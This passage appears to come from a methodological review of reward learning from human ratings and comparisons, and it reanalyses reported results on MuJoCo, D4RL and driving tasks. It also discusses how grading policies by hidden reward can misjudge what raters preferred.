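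Half an hour of rating produces more labels than half an hour of comparing, but not always more information. With two classes, an error-free rating carries one bit if half the clips are good, so the ratings provide up to 421 bits, compared with 261 for the comparisons. But if 90% of the clips are bad, as they may be early in training, each rating carries only 0.47 bits and the total falls to 197 bits, less than the comparisons provide. White and colleagues list this imbalance as a limitation of ratings.

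White and colleagues report that ratings produced policies as good as or better than those from comparisons, with similar averages on Cheetah. One participant's ratings on Cheetah produced a final reward below −10, while most other runs ended above 20. The researchers suspected that some participants had not understood the task, so they also plotted only the best three for each task. Ratings then did consistently better on both Cheetah and the swimmer. This selection is a problem because it depends on the results. If two methods do equally well on average but one varies more from person to person, its best three runs will look better. One of the authors, who knew the tasks well, also got better policies with ratings, but from a single run of each method. White and colleagues give standard errors for the participants' results but no significance tests.

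Using only two classes may have made the ratings less effective. In a separate test on Cheetah, an author rated clips using between two and eight classes, with three runs for each number. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. With simulated raters on Quadruped, two or three classes worked best. The two tests differ in both task and type of rater. The simulated raters divided the range of returns evenly, whereas a person can set a boundary wherever they see a difference, until there are too many classes to tell apart.

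In the questionnaires, participants said comparisons were more demanding than ratings and made them feel more insecure and discouraged. They thought they had done the task better with ratings, although they liked the two methods equally. One person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. Since everyone tried both methods, these answers are fairly good evidence that two-class ratings are less tiring.

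### R4 with eight participants

Kharyal and colleagues tested whether R4 still beats White and colleagues' older loss when the ratings come from people. They drew 100 ratings at random from each participant's full set, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train a SAC policy. They repeated this five times per participant. The table shows the average final returns, measured with the hidden reward.

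| Task | Participants | R4 | Older loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 7 | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 6 | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

R4 also learned significantly faster on both tasks. The samples are large enough to suggest which method is better, but not by how much. On Hopper, the 95% confidence interval for R4's advantage runs from about 250 to 1,120 points. The published statistics are consistent with a test that used six values per method on Hopper, one for each participant, but only five on Reacher, where seven people took part. Perhaps the researchers averaged over people on Reacher and compared the five repetitions, which would measure variation between training runs rather than between raters.

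The tests also treat the two sets of results as unrelated, although both methods learned from the same people's ratings. Comparing the methods person by person would be more suitable. The simplest such test only counts how often each method wins, and with six people it gives a significant result only if one method wins all six comparisons (p = 0.03). Five wins out of six give p = 0.22. Even six wins would be weak evidence about raters unlike these eight, seven of whom worked in computing.

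A policy can outperform those from another method and still be poor. On Reacher, R4's policies had a return of −28, worse than the average of −13 for the clips that participants rated. On Hopper, the return of 1,410 is not far above the 1,000 points a policy gets for standing still through a whole episode, and well below the reward threshold of 3,800.

Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 did only slightly better with simulated ratings than with human ones, and conclude that it is robust to the variability of human feedback. Their learning curves for this comparison are for Reacher. A small gap there is not very reassuring if both kinds of ratings produce policies that are worse than the average recorded clip.

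Participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged over six questions. Mental demand and effort both scored 2.29, and insecurity 1.29. They rated their own success at a middling 4.86. At most five people filled in the survey, but the average for each question is a multiple of one seventh, so there were probably seven forms, perhaps because two people filled one in for each task. Nobody in this study gave comparisons, so the low workload does not show that ratings are easier than comparisons. White and colleagues' questionnaires are better evidence for that, though their participants had only two classes to choose from.

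### Crowd labels on recorded movements

In a much broader test, Yuan and colleagues fitted reward models to crowd workers' comparisons and to simulated ones, then trained policies offline on the D4RL recordings with three algorithms: implicit Q-learning (IQL), conservative Q-learning (CQL) and TD3BC, which partly imitates the recorded actions. The reward model was either a simple network that scores each step separately or a transformer modelled on Preference Transformer, which takes the preceding steps into account and learns how much weight to give each step. The table shows average scores over three runs, where 100 corresponds to an expert.

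| Tasks | Algorithm | Hidden reward | Simulated labels, simple network | Crowd labels, simple network | Simulated labels, transformer | Crowd labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine running and hopping sets | IQL | 82 | 74 | 73 | 70 | 69 |
| | CQL | 78 | 51 | 50 | 52 | 56 |
| | TD3BC | 76 | 75 | 52 | 63 | 72 |
| Six ant mazes | IQL | 57 | 59 | 56 | 58 | 56 |
| | CQL | 51 | 29 | 37 | 46 | 50 |
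| | TD3BC | 19 | 28 | 24 | 22 | 25 |
| Nine robot-hand sets | IQL | 59 | 53 | 49 | 55 | 54 |
| | CQL | 2 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 42 |
| | TD3BC | 14 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

IQL, which gave the most consistent results, scored higher with simulated labels in all six comparisons, but never by much more than 4 points. The other two algorithms scored higher with crowd labels whenever the reward model was a transformer. With the simple network, they usually scored lower with crowd labels, and TD3BC scored 23 points lower on the running and hopping tasks.

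The crowd labels alone do not explain the worst individual results. On one Walker2d dataset, TD3BC with the simple network scored 26 with crowd labels and 86 with simulated ones, but the transformer reached 84 with the same crowd labels. On a Hopper dataset, IQL with the transformer scored 23 with crowd labels and 64 with simulated ones, while the simple network scored 87 with the crowd labels. In both cases the crowd labels contained enough information for a good policy, and the result depended on the network trained on them. The 64 is doubtful because the same score and spread also appear for TD3BC trained on the hidden reward.

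With so few runs, a single failed run can also create a gap between crowd and simulated labels. The 4-point difference for IQL with the simple network on the robot hand comes almost entirely from one set of hammering recordings, where crowd labels averaged 91 and simulated labels 127. The mean and spread for the crowd labels are consistent with two runs near 127 and one near 19.

Some rows reflect the algorithm more than the labels. In four of the six ant mazes, TD3BC scored close to zero whatever reward it was given. On the robot hand, CQL scored 2 with the hidden reward and at least 40 with either kind of label. Labels cannot be a better guide to the hidden reward than the reward itself, so CQL must have had trouble learning from that reward, perhaps because of the reward's scale.

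Kim and colleagues' expert labels for Preference Transformer often disagreed with simulated ones, and Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that simulated labels may be misleading. But in tests by Rajaram and colleagues, policies trained using Preference Transformer with mostly human labels scored about as well as policies trained on the hidden reward. Evidently, labels can disagree often without much effect on the policy's score. Many of the disagreements may concern pairs with nearly equal returns, where either answer does little harm. In offline training, good recordings can also make up for poor labels.

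### Grading people by the hidden reward

Nearly all the scores above measure hidden reward, whether the labels came from human or simulated raters. Suppose a rater consistently prefers a smooth gait that earns 10 points per clip to a flailing one that earns 12. A reward model that learns this preference will produce a smooth policy that scores 10, while a cruder model that learns only "faster is better" will produce a flailing policy that scores 12. The cruder model's score is 20% higher, so researchers who select methods by this score will select those that ignore what the rater wanted.

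The gap between results with human and simulated labels is hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues told their Hopper raters to put stability before distance. A policy that follows those instructions may hop more slowly and score lower as a result, so part of the shortfall in their results may come from raters following the instructions.

Kharyal and colleagues have the same difficulty. They value human ratings for capturing preferences that the hidden reward lacks, yet they grade the resulting policies by hidden return, which gives R4 no credit for learning those preferences. In their Reacher instructions, they described slow, controlled movements as better than fast, unstable ones. If the hidden reward penalizes every step away from the target, a slow arm will score worse than a fast one, even if all seven participants would have preferred the slow one. The poor returns on Reacher may therefore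 understate how well the policies satisfied the raters, but we can't tell because nobody asked the raters to judge those policies.

The difficulty is smaller when the instructions match the hidden reward. White and colleagues asked their Cheetah participants to make the robot run to the right as fast as possible, which is also the goal of the hidden reward. A low score on that task therefore suggests that the rater or the learner failed.

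A separate measure of success can also help. Yuan and colleagues graded policies for three driving tasks by how often the car succeeded, rather than by the reward they had written for training. That reward had eight terms, including penalties for collisions and lane changes, and took several rounds of adjustment. The table shows success rates for policies trained with IQL.

| Task | Hand-written reward | Simulated labels | Crowd labels |
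|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Cut-in by other cars | 85% | 81% | 80% |

Training on crowd labels worked clearly better than training on the hand-written reward for the left turn, but worse for cruising. In one illustrated left turn, the car trained on the hand-written reward ran into the vehicle ahead, while the car trained on crowd labels stopped and waited. Grading by the hand-written reward could have hidden this advantage, because a policy trained on that reward may score well on the reward's other terms. A success rate doesn't distinguish a comfortable ride from a jerky one, so Yuan and colleagues also measured speed and comfort, which were similar on average for the two rewards.

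### Asking people about the final behaviour

Researchers can also show the finished policy to people. Yuan and colleagues did this with a Walker whose resemblance to a human can be adjusted. Five people watched three recordings, made with the setting at 0.1, 0.6 and 1, without knowing which was which. All five correctly picked the most human-like recording, and four correctly picked the least. If five people guessed at random, they would all pick the most human-like recording once in 243 attempts on average. The test shows that people can tell these three recordings apart, but three are too few to show how reliably the policy follows the setting.

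Telling two similar policies apart takes more work. If people prefer one of them 60% of the time, a study needs about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of a significant result. At the pace of White and colleagues' participants, labelling these would take less than 25 minutes. But answers from one person tend to resemble each other, as do clips from one training run, so the researchers need several people and several runs to keep the comparisons independent.

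Researchers who use human evaluation also have to repeat the study for every new method, whereas a program can calculate the hidden reward any number of times. Muslimani and Taylor scored ten episodes after every 10,000 training steps, or 1,000 episodes in a run of a million steps, which is more than people could watch for each run. Human evaluation is therefore practical for final policies but not for whole learning curves.

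The raters themselves are the best judges of whether a policy does what they wanted. In the R4 study, each participant could have compared the policies that the two methods had learned from their own ratings, without being told which was which. Twenty comparisons would take a little over two minutes. The main difficulty is organisational, because the policies do not exist until training is finished. Participants would have to come back another day, and by then some may have dropped out or changed their standards.

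Choosing a task without a built-in reward, such as a backflip, avoids grading by the hidden reward but leaves researchers without a numerical score. White and colleagues watched videos of the policies that their six backflip participants had trained, and published the best one from each kind of feedback. They concluded that both methods can learn the backflip and that the version from ratings was closer to their own idea of a good one. They do not describe a blind comparison, and the best of six policies does not show how often a method works. Counting successful flips across all twelve policies would have taken little effort and been more informative.

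A written formula can supply the missing score, but it may fail to capture what people want, which is the problem that learning from human ratings was meant to solve. OpenAI's hand-written backflip reward produced a less elegant flip than human comparisons did, so a benchmark using that formula could score the clumsier flip higher.
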